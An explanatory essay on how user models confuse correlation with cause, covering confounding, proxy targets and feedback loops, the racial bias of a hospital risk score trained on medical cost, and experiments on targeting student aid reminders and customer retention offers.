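# When models of users mistake correlation for cause

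## Why a good prediction of behaviour can misread the person

A user model is what a computer system has learned or stored about a person and uses to decide how to treat them. It can be a score in a hospital database, a shopping site's profile of someone's tastes, or a pattern inside a neural network. *User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) dates the idea to the late 1970s. One early program, Grundy, suggested novels to readers based on the stereotype it had assigned them. For a long time such systems relied on forms, ratings and questionnaires. Many people found the forms tedious or didn't want to disclose so much, and designers turned to passive records of clicks, purchases, locations and viewing times.

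Most user models now rely on observational data, meaning records of what people did in ordinary circumstances, with nothing assigned at random. These records are plentiful and often predict behaviour well. But they rarely include the reason for the behaviour and never include what would have happened if the system had acted differently, so a system can predict people's behaviour accurately and still treat them badly.

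If someone opens a video app at 2 a.m. most nights, a few weeks of logs are enough to predict that they will probably open it again tonight. They may do it because they cannot sleep, or because they work a night shift and 2 a.m. is their lunch break. The shift worker may not need any help, because nothing is wrong. The prediction is equally good in both cases, so we can learn little from its success about why the person opens the app or what would help them.

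A person's need is what would improve their situation, judged by an independent measure or by the person on reflection. A proxy is a quantity that is easy to record, such as clicks or spending, which designers use in place of the one that matters. Purificato and colleagues define a user model as a structured representation of a user's preferences, needs, behaviours and demographic details. That is a fair description of practice, but it groups behaviour, which a system records directly, with preferences and needs, which it has to infer unless the user volunteers them.

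### Two outcomes, of which one is ever seen

Statisticians have a notation for describing whether an action would help. Let Y be an outcome someone cares about, such as hours of sleep tonight. Y(1) is the outcome if the system takes some action, such as switching off autoplay (the feature that starts the next video without a click) at midnight. Y(0) is the outcome for the same person on the same night if it does not. The treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If a user named Ana would sleep six hours with autoplay off and five with it on, the effect for her is one hour.

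Nobody can observe that hour. Ana has only one Tuesday night, and the app either switches autoplay off or leaves it on, so the log can hold a six or a five but not both. Trying the other setting on Wednesday doesn't solve this, because Ana may be more tired then. Nor does comparing her with Ben, who may differ from her in other ways. The standard name for this is the fundamental problem of causal inference. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, which applies this notation to automated decisions in courts, hospitals and welfare offices.

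Researchers can still estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0). In a randomised experiment, chance decides who receives the action, so the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates that average. Without randomisation, the analyst has to make assumptions. The main one is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who received the action was as good as random. A second is that people of every kind had some chance of receiving it and some chance of not receiving it. The first assumption often fails unnoticed. If a caseworker gave extra help to clients who seemed desperate, and nobody recorded that impression, the records will make the help look less effective than it was.

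An ordinary predictive model estimates the average of Y among people with characteristics X, regardless of which treatment they got. Liu and colleagues find that this design is more common in practice, even when the goal is to decide who should get an intervention.

### Four routes to a spurious association

A spurious association is a statistical link between two things that a system treats as cause and effect, although neither causes the other in that way. The statistical link itself can be real.

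The most familiar source is a confounder, a third factor that causes both of two correlated things. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with champagne. In its diagram, people who drink more champagne live longer, but among people with the same income, those who drink more die sooner. Income is the confounder because it increases both champagne drinking and lifespan.

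Suppose the video app has 1,000 users, 200 of whom have insomnia. Suppose 80% of those 200 open the app at 2 a.m., compared with 5% of the other 800. Suppose also that 70% of the users with insomnia and 20% of the others watch for hours, whatever time they open the app. Opening it at night then has no effect on how long anyone watches.

| Group | Users | Watch for hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
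| Open at 2 a.m., insomnia | 160 | 112 | 70% |
| Open at 2 a.m., no insomnia | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| **All who open at 2 a.m.** | **200** | **120** | **60%** |
| Do not, insomnia | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Do not, no insomnia | 760 | 152 | 20% |
| **All who do not** | **800** | **180** | **22.5%** |

The company does not record insomnia, so it has only the data in the two bold rows. Of night users, 60% go on to long viewing, compared with 22.5% of other users. That is a gap of 37.5 percentage points, even though the true effect is zero. The gap disappears when users with insomnia and users without it are compared separately.

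Night users are twice as likely as the average user to watch for hours (60% against 30%). That pattern would hold in a fresh sample from the same population, so the prediction would pass the usual accuracy test. But it can mislead someone who acts on it. A product team may take the 60% as a sign that night users want to watch more and turn autoplay on for them, when four-fifths of them can't sleep and their long viewing is a symptom of that. A colleague could make the opposite mistake and lock the app from midnight to five, expecting the share of this group who watch for hours to drop towards 22.5%. It would stay at 60%, because they would watch at other hours instead. And any offer of help with sleep that goes only to night users will miss the 40 people with insomnia who never open the app at night.

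Training a model on a proxy leads to a similar error. The designer wants to know who enjoys the app but cannot record enjoyment, so trains the model on viewing time. The model's output is then read as a measure of enjoyment, and anything correlated with viewing time looks like a sign of it. In the invented data, 70% of people with insomnia would be counted as enjoying the app, against 20% of sound sleepers, so the model would treat insomnia as a sign of enjoyment. Asking users for ratings does not fully solve the problem. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) treats even a user's own ratings as a proxy, because a system that optimises them can raise them with no matching gain in what the user would endorse on reflection. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. A bad proxy is not always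 the result of carelessness. Hospitals collect much of their data to bill insurers, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a developer looking for a proxy for illness finds data on spending.

The third route is selection, which concerns who appears in the data. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lent them money, and a court finds out whether defendants return for trial only if a judge released them. A model trained on such records has no outcomes for the people whom earlier decisions screened out. Selection can also create a correlation between unrelated behaviours. Among the 800 sound sleepers, night opening and long viewing are unrelated, since 20% watch for hours whether or not they open the app at night. If the company keeps records only of "active" users, defined as anyone who opens the app at night or watches for hours, all 40 night openers stay in the data, including 8 long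 viewers. Of the other 760, only the 152 long viewers stay. In the remaining data, 20% of night openers watch for hours, compared with 100% of everyone else, so opening the app at night appears to prevent long viewing.

The last route to a misreading is feedback from the system's own past actions. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes how recommending an item makes people more likely to rate it. The system then infers tastes from the ratings and bases its next recommendations on them. If autoplay raised long viewing among night users from 60% to 75%, the next round of training data would show a gap of 52.5 points instead of 37.5, and the case for autoplay would look stronger.

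The damage from such a loop is hard to measure on real platforms because nobody knows their users' true preferences. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, instead simulated communities of 100 users whose preferences they had set themselves. Repeatedly retraining the system on its own results made the users' choices more alike without making the users better off, and those who gained least from the system tended to be the ones whose choices had converged most. Because the users were artificial and had fixed tastes, the simulation doesn't show how large the effect would be on any real service. Still, the mechanism seems hard to avoid. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes the same bias in logged data, where recorded behaviour leans towards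 popular items if the deployed algorithm favoured them.

In principle, a company can avoid this problem by logging everything its system used to make each choice, but it can easily lose that advantage when it trains a new model without some of that information. Merkov and colleagues, who work at the advertising company Criteo, describe a hypothetical team that adds a second user characteristic to its recommender for one day, then decides it is not worth the engineering effort and trains the next model without it. Leaving the characteristic out makes it a confounder, because it affects what people click and also shaped what they were shown on the day the training data came from. In the simulation, the click rate fell when the new model went live and recovered a day later, once the training log came from a system that no longer used the characteristic. When the team ran both versions side by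 side and trained them on a shared log, the simpler version remained at a disadvantage throughout the comparison.

### The inversion problem

Suppose a company has dealt with all four routes except the proxy, and has decided that it wants to know what its users prefer. Preferences are mental states, but the data contain only behaviour, so someone has to infer one from the other. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe this difficulty as ubiquitous and compare it to sonar. A submarine commander can't see outside and has only the times at which sound pulses return. Those times can be converted into distances because physics supplies a model of how sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Behavioural data also need a model to interpret them, the researchers argue, but people skip that step because the data look like a direct picture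 of the mental state.

Their main illustration is a fictional smart pantry, which observes what a household eats and orders more of it. The maker wants customers to like the pantry enough to recommend it, and has no wish to sell snacks. The milk never runs out, and now and then the pantry orders something new that turns out to be delicious. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos and has been managing it by buying only a few small bags. The software detects that Doritos get eaten and orders larger bags, then more of them. It has correctly predicted what the owner will eat, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to.

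The second example concerns experts rather than consumers. Developers who automate the reading of X-rays usually train on radiologists' diagnoses, because a physical ground truth is rarely available. They want to capture the radiologist's expertise, but each diagnosis records only what a particular radiologist said at a particular hour. Errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start, according to research the paper cites. Some radiologists may also feel that a positive X-ray is due after a run of clear ones. A model that perfectly predicts their diagnoses also reproduces the effects of fatigue and any such expectation. The training data typically do not record how long the doctor had been working, so developers could not correct for fatigue afterwards.

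Collecting more records of the same kind improves the estimate of what people will do, but it does not show how their behaviour relates to what they want. If two households finish a large bag of snacks every evening, one happily and one with regret, their logs match, and another year of matching logs will not show which household has the regret. Researchers have proved limits of this kind for some settings.

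*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models each user of online media as having an impulsive side and a deliberate side. Each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive side, in which case the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate side decides whether to stay, and after each item there is a probability q that it still has something to gain from continuing. If the impulsive side never acted, longer sessions would mean a higher q, and a platform would be right to read them as a sign of happier users. When both sides act, a higher p also lengthens sessions, by keeping people watching after the deliberate side has nothing left to gain. The platform in this model aims only to improve its users' welfare, but it can still make them worse off by maximising session length.

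*The Inversion Problem* limits its claim to behavioural data used alone, and is fairly hopeful about combining that data with knowledge from outside the log. For example, clicking on an article is more automatic than reading it to the end, so when the two suggest different preferences, a designer has reason to suspect impulse. A platform can also survey a small sample of users about what they want on reflection, learn how their answers relate to behaviour, and apply that relation to everyone else. Search engines already make a similar correction when they discount clicks on the top result, because eye-tracking studies showed that people click there partly out of habit. The paper acknowledges that no general technique yet exists, that it lacks the kind of direct evidence of harm for automated experts that it has for social media, and that "true preferences" may be impossible to measure.

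Some recent systems try to infer the reasons anyway. *Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes that a system should keep several competing explanations of a behaviour and revise them as evidence comes in. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system called Dawn, which takes screenshots of a person's computer use over several days and uses a language model to connect scattered observations into statements about motives. Twelve participants rated actions proposed on their behalf by Dawn and by a version given only the details of the task. Dawn's proposals averaged 4.60 on a seven-point scale for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the others, and the ratings for immediate usefulness were identical.

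That result is encouraging, though small. The system also made mistakes. One participant found several statements skewed because the system had observed her only during spring break. The system told another that his cooking with friends was in tension with his research and that this was a problem. He agreed that there was a tension but didn't see it as a problem. Such ratings are also limited as evidence, because people may agree with a plausible story about their motives whether or not those motives drove what they did.

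### When prediction is enough

Many decisions don't require knowing why something will happen. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) illustrate this in *Prediction Policy Problems* with two decisions about rain. Someone considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and is considering an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather and the umbrella keeps off the rain whatever caused it.

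They put this in one line. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the decision's direct value given the outcome, and evaluating it requires a prediction of Y. The second is the value the decision has because it changes the outcome, and evaluating it requires a causal estimate of ∂Y/∂X₀. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and a prediction is enough. For the rain dance, the first term is zero, so the dance's value depends entirely on whether it causes rain.

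The video company makes both kinds of decision. To decide how much server capacity to reserve for the small hours, it needs the 60% figure, and insomnia is irrelevant. But turning on autoplay changes how people watch and sleep, so the 60% figure is not enough to decide whether to do it.

"Prediction Policy Problems" (Kleinberg et al., 2015) uses hip and knee replacement among older Americans as its example. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is worth having only for someone who lives long enough to benefit, whatever the eventual cause of death. The researchers used insurance claims from before surgery to predict deaths between one and twelve months afterwards. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the riskiest tenth. In a simulation, giving the riskiest patients' operations to eligible patients of middling risk averted about 10,500 futile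 procedures a year. This use of prediction still required some causal reasoning. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may have caused some of them, and the method suits only outcomes that the decision doesn't change. They also used visits for joint pain and similar signs to check whether the riskiest patients might have had the most to gain, and found no such pattern.

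Prediction can also be enough when the action does affect the outcome, provided the action works for almost everyone who receives it. Liu and colleagues give the example of cash help for people at high risk of losing their homes in Los Angeles. If the money is large enough to keep almost any recipient housed, whatever put them at risk, then the main task is finding the people at risk. But the claim that the money will work for almost everyone is causal, and it needs to be tested first.

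A model's predictions can also become inaccurate over time, because past outcomes reflect what institutions were doing when the records were made. If a court has since introduced services that keep released defendants out of trouble, a model trained on the older records will keep overstating their risk. Liu and colleagues borrow the name "zombie predictions" for this error.

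## A hospital programme that took past spending for illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programmes cost too much to offer to everyone, so health systems buy risk scores to help them choose patients. Health systems and insurers apply such scores to about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

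*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one of the most widely used scores. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. Its developers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme. This need not be true, but it reduces the task to predicting need. As the training target, the quantity a model learns to predict, they chose each patient's total medical spending over the coming year. The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race.

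This was a normal choice in the industry. The programmes were partly meant to save money, and insurers already had good data on spending. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used scores, it ranked them by how accurately they predicted cost.

### Accurate about cost, biased about illness

Illness raises spending only if it leads to care. A sick person has to find time to see a doctor, get to the clinic and trust the doctor enough to go back, and the doctor has to take the symptoms seriously and order treatment. If any of these steps fails, the patient costs the insurer less and so looks healthier in the claims data. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport or childcare. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended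 preventive care, which suggests that the relationship with the doctor affects how much care people receive.

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for patients with good access and $1,600 for patients with poor access. A predicted cost of $8,000 then means four conditions in the first group and five in the second. Even a model that predicted every patient's cost exactly would give these patients the same rank, so improving its accuracy would not fix the error.

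The real data looked much like this. The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For each year, they compared a patient's score with that year's spending, taken from claims, and with the patient's health, taken from medical records. Writing R for the score, C for cost and H for the number of active chronic conditions, they found:

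E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white]

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white]

Here E[C | R, Black] is the average cost of Black patients with score R, and the other terms are defined the same way. At the median score, the average cost was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

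Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, which connects the two results. Their care also differed, with less spending on specialists and planned stays for surgery and more on emergency visits and dialysis. A simple comparison of average spending would have hidden these differences, because Black patients in the sample were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540).

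A count of conditions ignores how severe each one is, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had worse results for diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure, anaemia and cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers estimated from earlier clinical studies that the HbA1c difference alone corresponds to 30% higher mortality.

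*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. That seems right, since sicker people do cost more on average and the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The error was treating the amount of care people use as a measure of how much they need.

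### Training on something other than cost

Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated how far the score was from treating equally sick patients equally. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

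The 46.5% figure appears in the paper's abstract, but no hospital could have reached it by this method. The simulation used health outcomes that nobody knew when the score was calculated, and it selected patients by race. The retraining experiments are a better guide to what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three new models that did not use race as an input and differed only in their target. They then examined the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest, in data that had not been used to train them.

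| Training target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share. It also lowered the share of costs captured by about a quarter, which matters to a health system that wants the programme to save money. Predicting avoidable cost is a compromise because it still concerns money but leaves out much of the routine and specialist care that people with good access use more.

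Doctors received information about patients who scored above the 55th percentile and decided whether to enrol them, but this check on the score corrected little. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then changed the target to an index combining health and cost and left the rest of the model alone. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement was expected because the new target included health, which was also used to judge the model.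 Still, this result shows that a commercial developer could make most of the correction with the data and software it already had.

A developer who has only the proxy to train on can predict the true outcome better by leaving out some inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that an input can improve predictions of a proxy while making predictions of the true outcome worse. In the simplest case, this happens when the input is correlated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions among people who are alike on the other inputs. Past spending is a plausible example. Between two patients with the same recorded illnesses, the one who spent more last year will probably spend more next year, but isn't necessarily sicker.

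They tested the idea on synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which imitate the originals without exposing anyone's data. Both of their models predicted cost, one from all 150 inputs and the other from the 128 that remained after past costs and demographic details were removed. However many places the programme had, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

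### Auditing a score against a direct measure of need

The method that exposed the error works for other scores too, and it doesn't require access to the inside of the model.

1. Draw a sample of people who already have scores.
2. Measure their need in a way that played no part in training the model.
3. Group them by score, and compare average need between groups of people at each level. The groups should be ones that may have had different access to help.
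4. Repeat the comparison with the training target in place of need.

The fourth step helps to locate the fault. If people with the same score match on the target but differ in need, as they did here, the problem is the choice of target. If they differ on the target as well, the model is also predicting the target inaccurately.

The sample doesn't have to be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compares total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as possible targets, using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. It reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a subset when measuring it for everyone would cost too much. Even a subset too small to train a model can show which inputs to leave out.

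Averages can still mislead if the groups are too broad. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the commercial score into a prediction of chronic conditions and tested it on the same synthetic records. Overall, it predicted 1.35 conditions per patient, close to the 1.36 observed. But it predicted 0.78 too few for patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the data, and too many for healthier patients.

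This helps to explain the racial gap. Black patients were more likely to be in that sicker group (49% against 33% of white patients), where the score underestimated everyone. Within the group, it underestimated Black patients by 0.61 more conditions than white patients. Recalibrating the score for the sickest patients would address the general underestimate but leave much of this difference between Black and white patients. When Modenesi and colleagues trained a model on condition counts instead, the overall racial gap was 0.13 conditions, compared with 0.65 for the converted score.

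### Diagnoses depend on access too

A condition enters a medical record only if someone diagnoses it. People who rarely see a doctor can have diabetes for years without a diagnosis, so a count of recorded conditions understates their illness, though less than spending does. If Black patients are more likely to have undiagnosed illness, the real difference at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8, and a model trained on diagnoses will still rank some Black patients too low.

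The flaw also makes the audit better at revealing unfairness than at ruling it out. If under-diagnosis is worse in the group with less access, a gap in diagnoses at the same score is good evidence of a gap in illness, but finding no gap is much weaker evidence that the score is fair. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that an audit against a recorded outcome can't detect bias in the outcome itself. In one of their results, for patients who had higher past costs but no routine laboratory tests, the score predicted 0.92 conditions and the records contained 0.20. The score may have been too high for these patients, or some of them may have had illnesses that nobody had tested for.

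*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision tools before hospitals adopt them, sets three conditions for a measure of need. The measure must not be derived from the training target or from the data used to construct that target. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than use. It must also come from outside the data pipeline that feeds the model. If no available measure meets all three conditions, the framework treats the result as a reason to obtain a better measure, not as a pass or a fail.

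By that standard, the count of conditions is a doubtful measure, because diagnoses were also among the score's inputs. Blood pressure and blood sugar are better, since they measure the body directly and the score didn't use them. But hospitals have those readings only for people who came in and had the test. Examining a random sample of members, including those who never book an appointment, would avoid this problem but cost far more than analysing existing records.

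### What regulators and the vendor did

In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators asked UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune. The study also found that the model predicted cost well, but that doesn't answer the complaint about discrimination. Obermeyer and colleagues reported that they were working with the manufacturer, unpaid, on a better target for a future version. The 84% reduction came from that early work, so it doesn't measure how the scores that hospitals later used have performed.

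New York's financial regulator told insurers in July 2024 to test their AI systems for bias, but Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes guidance on underwriting and pricing, which would not apply to a care-management score. A federal rule from the same year comes closer to covering one. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) banned discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". These include tools for predicting risk and allocating resources, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI*. Health organisations had until 1 May 2025 to comply, which included making reasonable efforts to identify where they used such tools. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center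 Stage* warned that staffing changes and new priorities at HHS had made enforcement uncertain.

That provision survived a court challenge. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the court struck down only the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. But federal policy has since moved away from such oversight. In July 2026, HHS (2026) ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI, the main civil rights law on race in federally funded programmes. As LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains, those regulations had covered discriminatory effects as well as intent. A score that excludes race and predicts cost is much easier to challenge for its effects than for its intent.

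Another rule, due to take effect on 28 December 2026, covers the software that holds patients' records. Certified products would no longer have to provide background information about decision-support tools or manage the risks of those tools, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Hospitals that want to know what a score was trained to predict may therefore have to ask for that information in their contracts.

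## Reminders for students and offers to customers: who is at risk and who can be helped

The developers of the hospital score assumed that the sickest patients gain most from a care programme, which even a perfect measure of illness would not have shown. Many other organisations similarly assume that the people at highest risk gain most from help. Colleges direct help to the students most likely to drop out, and phone companies offer discounts to the customers most likely to cancel. Even when these predictions are accurate, the help or discounts can go to people who do not benefit.

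Suppose a model gives two students each a 10% chance of renewing their financial aid on time, and neither does. One forgot about the form and the other has left college. A text reminder might have been enough for the student who forgot, but it would have made no difference to the one who left.

Let Y be 1 if a student renews on time and 0 otherwise. As before, Y(1) is the outcome with help and Y(0) the outcome without it. Targeting by risk means helping the people with the lowest E[Y(0) | X], which is their chance of renewing without help, given their characteristics X. Targeting by treatment effect means helping the people with the highest E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, break down the average outcome under any such rule:

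average outcome = E[Y(0)] + (share of people helped) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | helped]

The targeting rule doesn't change E[Y(0)], the average outcome if no one is helped, and the budget usually fixes the share of people helped. With both fixed, the rule changes the average outcome only through the average effect of help on the people it selects. Targeting by risk therefore does better than choosing people at random only if high-risk people respond more than average.

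The students least likely to renew might well gain the most from a reminder. A student with a 90% chance of renewing can gain at most 10 percentage points, while a student with a 10% chance could gain up to 90. Risk is also much easier to estimate than the effect of a reminder, because a risk model can be trained on old records of who renewed, without an experiment.

### Reminders about financial aid

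Students in the United States must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year, using the FAFSA form. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural science organisation, tested whether reminders would get more students to file by 30 June, a non-binding priority deadline. The two randomised experiments covered more than 53,000 community college students who had not renewed by February. Everyone received the colleges' usual emails. Students in the treatment groups also received texts and more emails, which told them, for example, that many people finish the form within 30 minutes, or where to get free help on campus.

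Athey, Keleher and Spiess analysed the results in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2024). The reminders raised the share of students who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 (6.4 percentage points before rounding) and from 38% to 50% in 2018 (12.1 points).

To find out which students the reminders had helped, the researchers used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how an effect varies with people's characteristics. It works as follows:

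1. Draw 3,000 random samples from the experiment's data.
2. In each sample, split the students into groups by characteristics such as age, grades and credits earned. Choose each split so that the estimated effect of the reminders differs as much as possible between the resulting groups, and stop when the groups reach a minimum size. The result is a causal tree.
3. To estimate the effect for a particular student, count how often each student in the data lands in the same group as that student across all the trees. Turn the counts into weights, so that similar students count for more.
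4. Calculate the weighted filing rate among students who received reminders, and subtract the weighted filing rate among students who did not.

If wᵢ is the weight of student i and Yᵢ shows whether that student filed, the estimate for a student with characteristics x is:

τ̂(x) = (Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, reminded students) − (Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, other students)

An ordinary prediction tree splits students to separate filers from non-filers. Suppose full-time students file at a rate of 50% with reminders and 45% without, and part-time students at 30% and 25%. Splitting them by enrollment status is useful for prediction because the two groups' filing rates differ by 20 points. A causal tree would not make this split, because reminders raise the filing rate by 5 points in both groups. The method also uses one set of outcomes to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects. Otherwise, a group with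 a few lucky results would appear to respond well to reminders.

For 2017, the estimated effects ranged from about zero to 15 points. They were noisy and exaggerated the differences between students. The real differences were roughly 55% to 80% as large as the forest predicted, depending on the year and the data available. But the forest's predictions still separated stronger responders from weaker ones. Students with above-median predicted effects gained about three to five points more from the reminders than the rest.

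Enrolment accounted for much of the variation in the reminders' effect. About 31% of the students in the 2017 experiment were not enrolled that spring, and the reminders helped them less. Some still responded, since students who drop out can return and may apply for the following year's aid.

### Which half of the students to remind

Athey and colleagues then estimated what would have happened in 2017 if the university could have reminded only half of the students. They needed no new experiment, because the reminders had been assigned at random. For any rule for choosing the half, some of the students it would select had in fact received reminders, and some of those it would leave out had not. The filing rates of these students show what the rule would have achieved. The researchers built each rule on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they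 had tested it on everyone, so that chance patterns in the training data would not inflate the results.

| Students reminded | Filing by the deadline | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0% |
| The half least likely to file | about 38.5% | under a third |
| A random half | about 40% | half |
| The half with the largest effects, according to the causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half chosen by a hybrid rule | about 41.7% | about 75% |
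| All | about 43.4% | 100% |

These figures adjust for differences in students' characteristics, which puts the full gain at 6.9 points instead of 6.4.

Reminding the students least likely to file worked considerably worse than reminding students chosen at random. The researchers' explanation is that students who are unlikely to file are also hard to persuade by text, and that nudges work best on people who are already close to acting. Starting with the students most likely to file worked well, and even beat the causal forest when the budget covered a large share of students. Someone who had guessed this in advance could have got good results from an ordinary prediction model, but they could not have learned from records made before the experiment which end of the ranking to start from.

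The hybrid rule combines an ordinary prediction with a very simple model of the reminder's effect:

log-odds of filing = α(x) + βt

Here t is 1 for a student who gets reminders and 0 for one who does not. α(x) comes from a prediction model and reflects the student's chance of filing without reminders. β comes from the experiment and is the same for everyone, but the effect in percentage points depends on the student's initial chance of filing. If reminders multiply the odds of filing by 1.5, a student with a 50% chance rises to 60%, while one with a 5% chance rises only to 7.3%, and one with a 95% chance to 96.6%. The rule therefore favours students in the middle of the range, and in this experiment it put those with a low chance of filing last.

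The hybrid rule requires estimating only one number about the reminders, so noise in the data harms it less than it harms a causal forest. A more elaborate version that also used the forest's estimates did no better. The hybrid rule's advantage over the forest alone is less certain than it looks in the table, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two shares overlap (67% to 84% for the hybrid rule and 60% to 77% for the forest).

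### Offers that made customers leave

The reminders do not seem to have discouraged anyone from filing, so a bad rule could at worst waste them. Offers to customers, however, can backfire. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports an experiment with 64,147 customers of a South American phone company, all of whom regularly spent more than their monthly plans covered. The company phoned 54,089 of them, selected at random, and encouraged them to move to a larger plan, which would have saved them money based on their recent usage. Anyone who agreed within a month got an extra $15 of credit in each of the next three months. The other 10,058 customers received no call.

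Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers who received a call left the company, compared with 6.4% of those who did not. That is about 1,900 extra departures.

The company could easily have missed this. Customers chose whether to accept the offer, and those already inclined to leave had less to gain from a new plan. Only 828 customers accepted, and 5.9% of them left, so an analyst who compared them with the customers who received no call would have wrongly concluded that the campaign worked.

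Ascarza and colleagues suggest two reasons for the harm. The call may have disrupted customers' habit of staying on the same plan. Even customers who turned the offer down were more likely to change plans afterwards than customers who received no call (8.2% against 6.5%), and some may also have looked at competitors. The call may also have reminded people how much they had been overspending.

The pattern of harm fits the second explanation. Earlier research had linked falling usage to a higher risk of leaving, but without a call, customers whose spending had been falling left at almost the same rate as the others (6.3% and 6.6%). The call raised departures by 4.6 points in the first group and 2.4 points in the second. In this experiment, falling spending helped predict how much harm a call would do but was a poor predictor of who would leave without one.

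Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, used two further experiments to compare ways of choosing customers, which that trial did not do. A membership organisation in North America included a gift with some of its renewal messages, and a phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza used the results, along with customers' past behaviour and demographic details, to estimate how sensitive each customer was to the offer.

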